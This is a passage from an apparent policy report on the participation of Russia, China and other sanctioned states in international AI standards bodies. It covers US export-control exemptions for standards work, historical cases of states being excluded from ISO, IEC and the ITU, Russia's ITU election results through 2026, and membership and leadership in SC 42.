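The June 2020 rule let Americans release low-level technology and software to Huawei within a standards organization. But it did not cover the other Chinese companies that the Commerce Department had added to the Entity List by then, including the AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2019. An American who could share information with Huawei without a licence would need one to share the same information if a SenseTime engineer was also listening. Companies told the department's Bureau of Industry and Security that the rule was discouraging them from taking part in standards organizations.

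In September 2022 the Bureau extended the permission to every company listed under the provision that covers most of the list. ANSI welcomed the change the same day for opening up the full range of standards work, in *New Commerce Rule Supports U.S. Stakeholder Participation in International Standards Setting* (2022). Others were less happy, partly because the rule didn't cover controls on military end users or the separate restrictions on Russia and Belarus. It also seemed to require an intention to publish a future standard, which left work on existing standards in doubt.

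The July 2024 rule removes certain information from the export rules altogether when people share it for a "standards-related activity", instead of adding another permission. A company therefore no longer has to work out which list each participant is on. The change also seems to allow sharing with Russia and Belarus under those rules, since a restriction on controlled exports can't apply to something the export rules don't cover. OFAC's sanctions still apply separately.

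The Bureau defines standards-related activity broadly, as the development, adoption or application of a standard, including revision, interpretation, implementation and conformity assessment. A "standard" is any document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes and production methods, for common and repeated use. The 2024 rule also dropped an earlier condition that compliance with the standard be voluntary, which matters now that laws such as the EU's AI Act build on standards.

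Two conditions limit the exemption, and a release has to meet both:

- The technology or software is ordinary enough. It must be absent from the Commerce Control List (a category called EAR99), on that list for anti-terrorism reasons only, or among certain kinds of encryption technology.
- The activity is for a published standard, or for one that the participants intend to publish. Charging a price or membership fee is fine as long as any interested member of the public could pay it.

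US export controls allow most of SC 42's work. An American doesn't need a licence to explain to a Huawei engineer why a robustness test gives unstable results, or to propose a definition of "bias". But no one can use the committee to share the design of an advanced AI chip, because the United States controls that technology for reasons other than anti-terrorism.

The publication condition would matter more for safety testing. If a group of governments wrote a test for whether a model can help with biological weapons and kept the questions secret, the test wouldn't be a published standard, so the exemption wouldn't protect an American who discussed controlled technology while writing it. This hasn't caused much difficulty because the narrow bodies that might prefer to work in secret don't have listed Chinese companies as members, but it would if they wanted Chinese experts to join.

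The Bureau also refused a blanket exemption for activity inside standards organizations. Some companies had asked it to protect general exchanges about emerging problems, and one said it was losing time-sensitive information about cyber incidents. A discussion of a security flaw might qualify for the existing exemption if it concerns a particular standard, but a general warning about a new kind of attack might not. The export rules do not cover information that is already public.

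The 2024 rule took effect on publication as an interim rule with a request for comments, and it appears to be still in force in December 2026. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. That November it suspended this expansion for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In November 2026, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

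If the expansion comes back in January, it shouldn't affect ordinary standards work, since the 2024 exemption applies no matter who receives the information, but it would make work outside the exemption harder. An American who wanted to send a more sensitive file to a Chinese colleague after a meeting would have to find out who owns the colleague's employer, and the owners of a private Chinese company can be hard to trace.

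### How much people hold back

People avoid some activities that the law allows, because an expert who breaks export law can face prison and cost the employer a large fine, but loses little by staying silent. Companies also find it hard to plan ahead. WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* quotes someone who had followed the issue as saying that companies sometimes "don't even know who will be at the table" until they arrive.

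Energistics, an oil and gas standards consortium, had members on ISO teams that included Iranians. It required its members to post every technical paper on its public website before giving it to the team, even if they believed the information was already well known. US export controls don't cover published information, so the Iranians could then read the papers.

Publishing material before bringing it to a standards body is sensible, and most AI standards could be developed this way. For example, a company could publish a paper on how it documents training data and then bring it to SC 42. This doesn't work for tests of dangerous capabilities, which have to stay secret. Publishing first also makes experts less willing to try out half-formed ideas, which is much of the purpose of working groups.

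Other organizations excluded people. In late May 2019 IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers. It dropped the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The law had not required the restriction, which suggests that even a large organization with competent lawyers can quickly overreact.

The Bureau said in 2024 that, under the earlier rules, US companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed companies other than Huawei were taking part. It also said that standards bodies had begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. The Bureau concluded that losing US influence was a greater threat to national security than releasing some low-level technology.

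The evidence for this is thin, though, and consists largely of public comments on the rules. The Bureau counted only nine relevant comments on the 2022 version, six of which said that the controls were still hindering US participation. One organization expected its legal department to forbid it from attending any meeting where listed companies might appear, while another said that the 2022 rule had reduced its compliance work. People who write to the government about a rule usually want it changed, and these commenters had good commercial reasons to want it loosened.

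No published count of attendance seems to exist for either US companies or listed Chinese ones, though it wouldn't be very hard to make one. Someone with access to attendance records could compare committees with and without listed companies before and after May 2019, and again after July 2024. If US attendance fell only in the committees with listed companies and later recovered, the Bureau's account would look right. Attendance records wouldn't show whether Americans who came had stayed silent, but counting written contributions would identify some of those cases.

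### Buying the standard and getting a certificate

A finished standard is the easiest thing to share under US law, because the exemption for publications plainly covers it. Germany has been stricter. Its standards body, DIN, stopped selling and licensing standards to Russia in March 2022, citing European sanctions but no specific provision.

DIN's halt mainly affects Russian companies that want European documents. Russia can get international standards through its own membership in ISO and IEC, and GOST R can publish Russian versions of them. A Russian developer who wanted the German edition of EN 18286 would have to find another source if the halt is still in force. It isn't obvious how this improves safety. The document isn't secret, since anyone outside Russia can buy it, and a developer who can't read a safety standard is less likely to follow it.

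Getting a certificate is much harder than taking part in drafting, because the exemption that protects drafting covers publications, and an audit is a service. The 2024 US export rule counts conformity assessment as a standards-related activity, which frees some of the technical exchange during an audit, but sanctions can still forbid the audit itself. In December 2022 the EU banned its companies from providing technical testing and analysis services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 may not count as technical testing, since the auditor mostly examines procedures.

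A certificate is also of little use abroad unless other countries recognize it. Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the arrangement under which accreditation bodies accepted each other's work, so that a certificate from one country would count in another. In May 2022, IAF announced in its *Additional Statement Regarding the Situation in Ukraine* that it would not work with any person or organization under national, international or US sanctions, and that its members couldn't either. An accreditation body could lose its IAF membership or have it suspended if a certifier it accredited served a sanctioned company or one whose products were under an import ban.

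The IAF's rule went well beyond what sanctions law required of many members. IAF was a US corporation and had to follow US law, but an accreditation body in Brazil or Turkey normally doesn't have to. Under the rule, such a body risked suspension if a certifier it had accredited audited a Russian company on the SDN list, the US blacklist of sanctioned people and organizations. Suspended members couldn't attend meetings, vote or comment on documents.

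The effects would differ a lot between companies. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and one of Russia's main AI developers, has been on the SDN list since April 2022, so it couldn't get an accredited certificate under the rule. A small Russian AI company on no list could in principle have got one if a certifier was willing to take it on. Huawei is on the Entity List but not the SDN list, so the rule as IAF worded it doesn't seem to apply.

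IAF applied a looser rule to its own meetings. It cited Mujica's letter and allowed technical representatives from any country who weren't under sanctions themselves. IAF closed on 1 January 2026, and Global Accreditation Cooperation, which took over its work, may handle sanctioned companies differently.

### The EU's plan for high-risk suppliers

US export controls restrict the people who talk to Huawei. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed restricting suppliers directly, in a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Under the text that the Council of the EU published, a "high-risk supplier" could not help develop or assess European cybersecurity standards, or take part in consultations or decisions about them. It would also lose any European cybersecurity certificate it held and could not be accredited to certify others.

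Unlike the US rules, this would be a real exclusion. Huawei is a member of ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, and could lose its say on ETSI's cybersecurity standards. The bar would cover only cybersecurity, so it would probably apply to a standard on protecting AI systems from attack but not to EN 18286, the AI Act's standard on quality management.

Member states have reportedly dropped one of the proposal's main parts, which would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026; Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026). Most observers expected the Commission to use this power against China. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, Le Monde Informatique reported.

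The bar on standards work could survive this change. Under a separate procedure in the January text, the Commission can name a specific company that poses a significant risk to at least three member states, without designating a country, and the same bar then applies to that company. Member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final law, and they could keep, narrow or remove the bar.

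The January text covers European standards but not those of ISO and IEC, which CEN and CENELEC often adopt. Huawei could therefore lose its place in European standards work and still help write an ISO and IEC cybersecurity standard that Europe later adopts, unless regulators decide that this counts as taking part in European work.

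## How ISO, IEC and the ITU have treated isolated states since 1945

Since 1945, governments have asked ISO, IEC and the ITU several times to exclude a state because of a war or its regime. The ITU has sometimes agreed, but ISO and IEC have almost always let the state stay. If the EU bars high-risk suppliers from its cybersecurity standards work, it will be taking a step that these three bodies have rarely taken against a country.

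The ITU began the postwar period without Germany, Japan and Spain. Germany and Japan were under occupation when the ITU's members rewrote its treaty at Atlantic City in 1947, and the members agreed that both could join once the occupying authorities allowed it. They kept Spain out because the UN General Assembly had recommended in December 1946 keeping Franco's government out of the UN's agencies, and the ITU was about to become one. They decided that Spain could return only after the Assembly dropped the recommendation. It did so in November 1950, and Spain rejoined soon afterwards.

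### The Soviet Union in ISO and IEC

The Soviet Union was in ISO from the start. Delegates from 25 countries met in London in October 1946 and agreed to found the organization. The Soviet delegation wanted Russian to be an official language alongside English and French, and the others accepted on the understanding that the Soviets would do the translating. The founders also gave the Soviet Union a guaranteed seat on ISO's first Council, along with China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States.

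ISO did not suspend its Soviet member after Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 or Afghanistan in 1979. It held its 1967 General Assembly in Moscow. A Soviet engineer, V. I. Popkov, was president of IEC in the mid-1970s, and Vasily Boitsov, the head of the Soviet standards agency, was president of ISO later in the decade. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout this period, but they did so through their own trade controls, not through the standards committees.

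The Soviet bloc took part in ISO but still wrote its own standards through its trade organization, the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance. In 1965 and 1966, ITU members failed to agree on a single system for color television, partly because France and the Soviet Union had already agreed to use the French one. Europe had two incompatible systems for decades.

### South Africa at the ITU

The ITU's longest exclusion of a member began in October 1964 at a Geneva conference to allocate broadcasting frequencies in Africa. African delegations refused to sit with South Africa because of apartheid, or with Portugal because of its colonies. The conference ended without a plan, and the ITU had to hold it again in 1966.

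In 1965, the ITU's plenipotentiary conference in Montreux voted to exclude South Africa's delegation. Western delegations objected that the treaty gave the conference no power to do so. This was a fair reading, since the treaty didn't mention exclusion, but the African states and their supporters had enough votes to pass the exclusion. Later conferences extended the ban to all ITU meetings. It lasted until 1994, when South Africa held its first election open to all races and the plenipotentiary conference in Kyoto restored its full participation.

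South Africa remained a party to the treaty for those 29 years, so it still had a duty to avoid interfering with other countries' radio stations, but it lost its say in the meetings that wrote the rules. Its absence also affected its neighbors, who had to plan their frequencies around a large transmitting country whose engineers weren't there to answer questions. The 1964 conference shows that keeping a state in can cause problems too, since the African states were willing to go without a frequency plan for two years.

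ISO seems to have kept the South African Bureau of Standards, one of its founding members, as a member throughout.

### The attempt to exclude Israel

Israel came close to the same treatment in 1982. It invaded Lebanon that June, and when the ITU's plenipotentiary conference opened in Nairobi in September, Arab states proposed excluding it from the conference and all other ITU meetings.

In late September, the General Conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and suspended its participation in the agency for several months. In October, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States would leave any UN body that excluded Israel and withhold its payments. The Nairobi conference then voted 61 to 57 to drop the exclusion and passed a resolution that only condemned Israel.

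If three votes had switched, the result would have changed, so the American threat probably decided it. Congress turned the policy into law in 1983, requiring the United States to suspend its participation in any UN agency that illegally expelled Israel or denied its credentials.

The Nairobi conference also renewed the ban on South Africa. Both proposals had the same doubtful legal basis, and in both cases a large group of states thought the government should not take part. The cases differed in that no major contributor was prepared to leave the ITU over South Africa.

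### Taiwan's absence

The Republic of China was a founding member of ISO. It stopped paying its dues after its government fled to Taiwan in 1949, and ISO ended its membership in 1950. The People's Republic of China joined in 1978.

In October 1971 the UN General Assembly decided to give China's seat to Beijing, and the ITU's Council did the same in 1972. According to Xinhua, China has sat on the Council ever since. Taiwan has had no seat at the ITU since 1972.

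Phone companies used 886 as Taiwan's country code for decades while the ITU listed the number only as reserved. The ITU now lists it under "Taiwan, China". ISO's standard on country codes follows UN usage and calls Taiwan a province of China. Taiwan sued ISO over this in 2007, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2010.

Taiwanese engineers take part in international standards work through companies and associations. The Taipei Computer Association is a partner organization of SC 2, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on character sets, and its experts help decide which Chinese characters go into the universal character set that nearly every computer uses. China's national body is a full member of the same subcommittee. The chip company MediaTek works on mobile phone standards in 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organizations whose 5G technology the ITU has adopted in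 a Recommendation. A Taiwanese engineer's work can therefore end up in an ITU text even though Taiwan has no vote in the ITU.

These routes work best where companies do most of the drafting. They would be less useful for a text on what governments should require of AI developers, because no company can speak for Taiwan's regulators.

### Iran, North Korea and Cuba

Iran, North Korea and Cuba have been members of ISO for decades, through several rounds of sanctions. But sitting on a committee can mean very little. In SC 2, for instance, all three were observers in 2023, while Russia was a participating member.

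Iran has been the most active of these states. Its standards body has run the secretariat of ISO's committee on cosmetics, which published ISO 22716, a standard on good manufacturing practice, in 2007. In 2011, a year after greatly tightening its sanctions on Iran, the EU listed the European version, so that cosmetics makers who follow it are presumed to comply with EU law. European regulators evidently judged the document by its contents. In this case, a sanctioned state clearly held an office in ISO without making the resulting standard unusable in the West. This is limited evidence, though, because a secretariat organizes the work and doesn't decide what a standard requires, and cosmetics are not a very sensitive subject.

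North Korea's best-known intervention was its 1999 proposal to SC 2 to rearrange the Korean part of the universal character set, which it thought followed South Korean practice too closely. The United States voted against starting the project. Rearranging the characters would have broken software and documents that used the existing codes, and the committee didn't do it. North Korea also asked for dozens of extra symbols, and the committee accepted a few, including the hot-drink sign that phones now display as a cup of coffee.

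Cuba has been more visible at the ITU, where it complained for years about TV Martí, a US government station that broadcasts to Cuba. In 1990 the ITU's frequency board found that the station was interfering with Cuban broadcasts, but the United States kept transmitting. In 2023 and 2024 the board's successor, the Radio Regulations Board, made a similar finding in Iran's favor, concluding that Starlink satellite terminals were operating in Iran without permission.

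Cuba also does well in ITU elections. In 2022 it won a seat on the ITU's Council with 161 votes, two more than the United States, according to the ITU's published results. The Americas had nine candidates for nine seats, so Cuba would have won anyway, but 161 states still chose to vote for it. Iran, which had to compete for a seat in Asia, lost with 91 votes, while China took the last Asian seat with 135.

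### Russia and the standards bodies in March 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the standards bodies had to decide within days how to treat Russia. ISO postponed all technical meetings under Russian leadership until further notice, "in agreement with our member in Russia", according to Mujica (2022), in *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*. He added that ISO remained committed to hearing all voices. Russian experts could still attend meetings led by other countries, and GOST R, Russia's member body, kept its vote.

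IEC did much the same. Philippe Metzger, its Secretary-General, told members that the Russian National Committee had agreed to suspend the committee activities it led. He described IEC as an open and neutral platform and said its leadership was recommending a special Board meeting to discuss the matter further.

Some members wanted a stronger response. Karen Batt, head of international work at Standards Australia, said ISO and IEC should condemn the violence and support efforts to pressure Russia, according to the Australian trade magazine Pump Industry. Standards Australia also said it respected the decision of any contributor who stayed away from committee work involving Russian institutions, but it didn't call for Russia's expulsion or withdraw from any committee itself.

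The interruption was probably short. In September 2022 the head of GOST R, Anton Shalaev, led a delegation to ISO's General Assembly in Abu Dhabi and said that Russia had kept its rights to chair committees and run their secretariats (Russian Standardization Institute, 2022). He said Russian experts had online access to the ISO and IEC databases and could help write standards. Shalaev had an incentive to present Russia as unaffected, and the right to run a committee doesn't ensure that other countries attend. Still, Russia seems to have kept these positions.

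The technical loss was small. Shalaev said that ISO and IEC adopted four standards initiated by Russia in 2021, the year before the invasion, and called this a first since the Soviet period. ISO alone publishes more than a thousand standards a year.

### The European bodies

CEN and CENELEC went much further. In early March 2022 they suspended cooperation with the Russian and Belarusian standards bodies, effective immediately, and blocked those bodies' experts from CEN and CENELEC documents and online systems. Cinzia Missiroli, their director for standardization, also asked committee officers to exclude any Russians or Belarusians taking part informally. She cited the measures the European Council had approved in the first week of the war.

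The decisions ended exchanges of experts and information with Russia and Belarus, which had no vote in CEN or CENELEC. They also affected countries that had no part in the invasion, because CEN and CENELEC suspended cooperation with the Euro-Asian Interstate Council, a regional standards organization whose twelve members included Ukraine. Joint projects on lifts and lighting stopped.

Missiroli then clarified that experts from Ukraine, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova could carry on, because those countries had their own agreements with the European bodies. Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan were not on her list, so they apparently lost their link through the regional council. Cutting off an organization to exclude one member state often excludes other members too.

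The European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT), through which European regulators coordinate radio frequencies and agree common positions for the ITU, suspended Russia and Belarus after several members asked its presidency for a vote by letter. Thirty-four members voted in favour, one abstained and none voted against. The suspension took effect at midnight on 18 March 2022 and has no end date, according to the decision reproduced in ICQ Podcast's *Russia and Belarus Suspended from CEPT membership* (2022).

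According to *Outcasting the Aggressor*, Buscemi's 2022 study of the international organizations that acted against Russia, eleven members did not reply to the letter. That makes 46 members apart from Russia and Belarus. A suspended state needs the support of two-thirds of the members to return, which would be 31 of the 46. Sixteen members could therefore keep Russia out indefinitely, even after a peace agreement.

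CEPT's founding arrangement had no provision for suspending a member on these grounds. Buscemi found the same gap in four other organizations, including the International Labour Organization and CERN, the particle physics laboratory. She says the organizations acted anyway because governments wanted to respond at once and considered the legal basis later. Her table of thirteen organizations that formally limited Russia's participation between February and June 2022 does not include the ITU.

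### Russia's elections at the ITU

Russia's losses at the ITU came through elections. At the plenipotentiary conference in Bucharest in September and October 2022, Rashid Ismailov of Russia ran for Secretary-General against Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States and lost by 139 votes to 25.

Russia also failed to win re-election to the Council, which oversees the ITU's budget and policy between conferences, and to the twelve-member Radio Regulations Board. Belarus ran for the Council too and got only 44 votes.

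Russia had more support than the contest for Secretary-General suggests. In the 2022 Council election, the seven candidates from Eastern Europe and Northern Asia received 840 votes for five seats. If every state voted for five candidates, about 168 states took part, and the 73 that chose Russia were about 43% of them. A state could support Russia for the Council without opposing any particular country, whereas a vote for Ismailov was a vote against the United States.

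In 2024 Ukraine blocked the Russian candidates for leadership posts in the ITU's study groups for 2025 to 2028, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. These posts matter more for AI standards than a seat on the ITU Council, because study group chairs manage the drafts.

Russia did better in the ITU's development sector, which helps poorer countries build networks. In November 2025 the World Telecommunication Development Conference gave posts to three Russian experts, including as vice-chairs of an advisory group and a study group, according to the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), an organization of mostly post-Soviet telecoms administrations that includes Russia. The RCC complained that the Russians had to face a formal vote, whereas the conference would normally approve a region's agreed candidates if no one objected. They won, so at least part of the ITU's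 membership was willing to give Russians an office three and a half years into the war.

The next big test was the plenipotentiary conference in Doha in November 2026. According to *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, some diplomats expected the mood to have changed because countries were tired of the war, and several wanted to rebuild trade with Moscow and were reluctant to oppose it publicly. Russia also had an early advantage. ITU's *Elections*, a list of candidates from about May, showed only Kazakhstan, Russia and Uzbekistan standing for its region's five Council seats, so Russia would have won a seat uncontested if nobody else had entered.

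Other candidates entered, and on 16 November Russia lost the elections for both the ITU Council and the Radio Regulations Board. It got 72 votes for the Council, and the five seats went to Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). The same five countries had won in 2022.

| Election | 2022 | 2026 |
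|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General | Lost, 25 votes to 139 | No Russian candidate |
| Council | Lost, 73 votes | Lost, 72 votes |
| Radio Regulations Board | Lost, 57 votes | Lost, 58 votes |

Russia's support at the ITU barely changed in four years. If governments were growing weary of the war, this did not win Russia more votes. Some states may have returned to supporting Russia while others stopped, but these changes are unlikely to have cancelled out almost exactly in two separate elections.

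It is less certain that the war explains the losses. Russia held a Council seat before the invasion and lost it seven months after, which is strong evidence that it does. The seat on the Radio Regulations Board is less clear, because the Board handles complaints about interference with satellite signals. The ITU had already upheld such complaints against Russia, so a state could have had a purely technical reason to keep a Russian off the Board. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) attributes the defeats to the invasion. Alexander is a former US official who worked on internet policy. The long dispute between Washington and Moscow over government control of the internet may also have lost Russia some votes.

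China kept its seat on the ITU Council, and its candidate, Cheng Jianjun, won another term on the Radio Regulations Board and is due to chair it in 2027, according to Xinhua.

### What the Doha conference decided on AI

The conference set the ITU's priorities for the next four years, which include AI standards for security and interoperability (the ability of different systems to work together). Delegations from 179 of the 194 member states took part, and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal decisions (CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*). Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, describes the outcome as a consensus.

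The ITU adopted its first general resolution on AI, Resolution 214, in 2022. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* lists six proposals to change it at the Doha conference, from the United States, Australia, the African, Arab and European regional groups, and China, India and Vietnam together. It lists no proposal from Russia. The United States wanted to stop the ITU from supporting work on AI governance, regulation and ethics. The ITU has so far limited access to the provisional Final Acts to authorized users, so outsiders can't check which of the proposed changes were adopted.

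The most restrictive proposal on the ITU's AI work came from the United States, not Russia. Russia lost two elections in Doha, but it does not need a Council seat to object to an AI text. It still sits in the study groups, where one state's objection can block a Recommendation with policy implications.

### Who lost what

The cases fall into a fairly consistent pattern once membership is kept apart from everything else a state can lose.

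| State and body | Reason | What it lost | What it kept | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, ITU | Franco's government | Membership | Nothing | 1947 to about 1951 |
| South Africa, ITU | Apartheid | Conferences and meetings | Membership | 1965 to 1994 |
| Israel, ITU | Invasion of Lebanon | Nothing | Full participation | Vote in 1982 |
| Taiwan, ISO | Unpaid dues | Membership | Nothing | Since 1950 |
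| Taiwan, ITU | Beijing took China's seat | Representation | Nothing | Since 1972 |
| Soviet Union, ISO and IEC | Three invasions | Nothing | Membership and offices | 1947 to 1991 |
| Iran, North Korea and Cuba, ISO | Sanctions | Nothing | Membership | Continuing |
| Russia, ISO and IEC | Invasion of Ukraine | Meetings it led, for a time | Membership and vote | From March 2022 |
| Russia, CEN and CENELEC | Invasion of Ukraine | Access for its experts | Nothing | From March 2022 |
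| Russia, CEPT | Invasion of Ukraine | Membership rights | Nothing | From March 2022 |
| Russia, ITU | Mainly the invasion | Council seat and other posts | Membership and vote | From 2022 |

No UN member appears to have lost its membership of ISO, IEC or the ITU because of how it treated its neighbors or its own people. Spain, which might seem an exception, wasn't in the UN at the time. Regional bodies acted much faster against Russia, unsurprisingly, since most of their members were already sanctioning it.

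Russia has remained in ISO and the ITU for different reasons. ISO's Council could probably exclude a member by a vote of eleven or fewer, so Russia remains because ISO's members chose to keep it, or at least because nobody has gathered those few votes. ITU members would have to amend the Constitution to expel Russia, and the Doha results suggest that they couldn't. If the 72 states that wanted Russia on the ITU Council all opposed its expulsion, they would make up more than a third of the ITU's 194 members, enough to block an amendment at any conference.

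A state must win more votes than its rivals to be elected to an office, but it can keep its membership with just enough support to block a two-thirds majority against it. Russia's 72 votes were far too few for a seat on the ITU Council but more than enough to keep it in the ITU.

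## Who takes part in the bodies that write AI standards in 2026

Russia's membership of ISO, IEC and the ITU looks secure, but how much it matters for AI depends on which bodies write the standards. In 2026 these are mainly SC 42, the ITU's study groups, the International Network, and JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up to write standards for the EU's AI Act. WAICO, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are newer and haven't written any standards, but they might influence the bodies that do.

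The table covers China, Taiwan and the five states under broad sanctions, which are Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

| Body | What it produces | Who may join | Which of the seven take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | International standards and technical reports | National bodies in ISO or IEC | China and Russia as P-members; the other four sanctioned states may join |
| ITU study groups | Recommendations | UN member states, and companies as Sector Members | All except Taiwan |
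| JTC 21 | European standards, some with legal effect under the AI Act | National bodies of 34 European countries | None |
| International Network | Guidance on testing advanced AI | Governments that the members invite | None |
| WAICO | No standards yet | States that sign up to its founding agreement | China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba; Iran and North Korea unconfirmed |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion among governments and others | All 193 UN member states | All except Taiwan |
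| UN scientific panel | Reports on the evidence about AI | 40 experts, who sit as individuals | No state has a seat |

### SC 42

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 had 49 participating members (P-members) and 26 observing members (O-members) in September 2025, about 15% more national bodies than a year earlier. It had published 40 documents, eight of them in the previous year, and had 61 more in progress. Its new projects included one on reporting AI incidents and one on the risks of generative AI. The OECD, which has no vote, proposed another.

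More than 800 experts work on these documents, but only about 250 attend the plenaries, the meetings of the whole committee, and half of those join by video. Attendees at SC 42's April 2026 plenary in Singapore came from just over 35 countries, so perhaps half of the members sent nobody.

The American chair, Wael William Diab, serves until the end of 2027, according to ISO. Below the chair, convenors lead the working groups. The committee's business plan names the holders of 19 posts in all. The American and Irish national bodies supplied four each, the Japanese three and the British two. Six other countries, including China, have one post each, and Russia has none.

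Irish and British convenors lead the groups that matter most for safety. One Irish convenor leads the group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, and another leads the group on trustworthiness, which includes bias and robustness. Two British experts jointly lead the work on testing AI systems. The Chinese-led group on computational approaches mostly works on subjects such as training efficiency and smaller models. Its plans for five or more years ahead include a "potential AGI related topic", but give no further detail.

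A convenor runs the meetings but can't impose a text, because the experts have to agree on it. Who holds the convenor posts is still a fair sign of who has been trusted to organize the work.

Open disagreement seems rare in the full committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) covers 34 resolutions from a meeting in Versailles and states that they passed unanimously unless otherwise noted. The secretariat would be unlikely to use that wording if objections were common. But many plenary resolutions only set up groups or start projects, and members who dislike a draft usually object earlier, in the working group.

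### China's 78 standards

On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees the country's standards, said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular industries.

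The 29 foundational international standards whose development China leads include unfinished work. 付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, describes them with a word that means researching and drafting. The regulator coordinated 15 technical bodies that work on the 49 industry standards. Officials gave examples from smart cities, factory maintenance, logistics and water management. Some of these use AI only as one tool among several, and few would count as safety standards.

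The 29 foundational standards are the better measure of China's role in SC 42, which had about 100 finished and unfinished documents in September 2025. If all 29 belonged to SC 42, China would be leading somewhat under 30% of its work. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 29 concern how people interact with computers, and ISO and IEC have a separate subcommittee for user interfaces. SC 42 has also probably added projects since September 2025.

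The figure of 78 in 付's report is a different one. It refers to the national standards that China is translating into 12 languages, and China has published the first 15 foreign-language versions. Other countries may choose to use these standards, but no international committee has voted on them.

China's share of the experts is more impressive. It has almost 400 registered experts in ISO and IEC work on AI, according to *我国已牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026) in the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报). Even if only half of them work in SC 42, they would be about a quarter of its 800 or so experts. Some registered experts may do very little, but a country with this many can send someone to nearly every working group, which a small national body can't do.

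Two Chinese proposals directly concern safety. One is for a standard on the security of services that run large language models for customers. The Chinese word in the proposal, 安全, can mean either safety or security, so it is unclear from the title alone how much of the standard would cover harmful behavior by the model. The other is a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and "poisoned" models. The regulator says China developed it with several other countries. It is probably the project on the same subject that SC 42's business plan listed in 2025.

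The Chinese government organizes much of the country's work on international AI standards. In April 2026 the China Electronics Standardization Institute brought more than 30 senior figures from companies including Huawei, Alibaba, SenseTime and iFlytek to Beijing to discuss these standards. Officials from two ministries and the market regulator also attended, according to *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. Three of those four companies are on the US Entity List but are evidently still planning work on international standards.

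The institute's vice president, Fan Kefeng, also led the Chinese delegation to the plenary of SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, in Chengdu in November 2025. As host, China had 29 of the more than 100 delegates. SESEC reports that Chinese experts kept their posts as convenors of the groups on smart cities and uncrewed aircraft, and that one became convenor of a new group on neuromorphic computing, which builds chips loosely modelled on the brain. But Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of the subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, which has a Chinese chair, and a group is now revising that scope.

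### What Russia has contributed

Russia's contribution to SC 42 is much smaller. In February 2023 the Institute of the Information Society reported that Russian experts had taken part in developing 23 draft standards in SC 42, which could mean writing whole sections or sending a few comments. The experts came from three universities, a philosophy and law institute in the Urals, and the Institute of the Information Society. The same account mentions the technology company Yandex, but as one of the organizations that paid for eight documents with their own money, and these were apparently Russian national standards.

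Russians were absent from SC 42's leadership before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so sanctions alone do not explain their absence. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists former SC 42 officers, none of them from the Russian national body. It also names the editors whom the committee reappointed to 11 projects in October 2020. Britons edited four, Germans and French two each, and an Indian, a Japanese and a Chinese editor one each.

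SC 42 planned to hold its April 2021 plenary in St Petersburg, Russia, but postponed it to October 2021 and then met online because of the pandemic.

Russia has kept attending meetings of the parent committee. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed Russia, Belarus, Iran and China among the P-members at its plenary in Darwin, Australia, in May 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) listed all four again in Chengdu, and SESEC also mentions Russian delegates there. Of the four, ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed only Russia and China at the São Paulo plenary in May 2026.

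The absence of Belarus and Iran from São Paulo is hard to attribute to sanctions. Both took part in the Darwin meeting even though Australia has sanctions on them, while Brazil has none of its own. Cost, distance or a clash of dates could explain their absence just as well, and Norway was also missing from São Paulo. If Belarus and Iran miss the next few plenaries, their absence will need a more lasting explanation.

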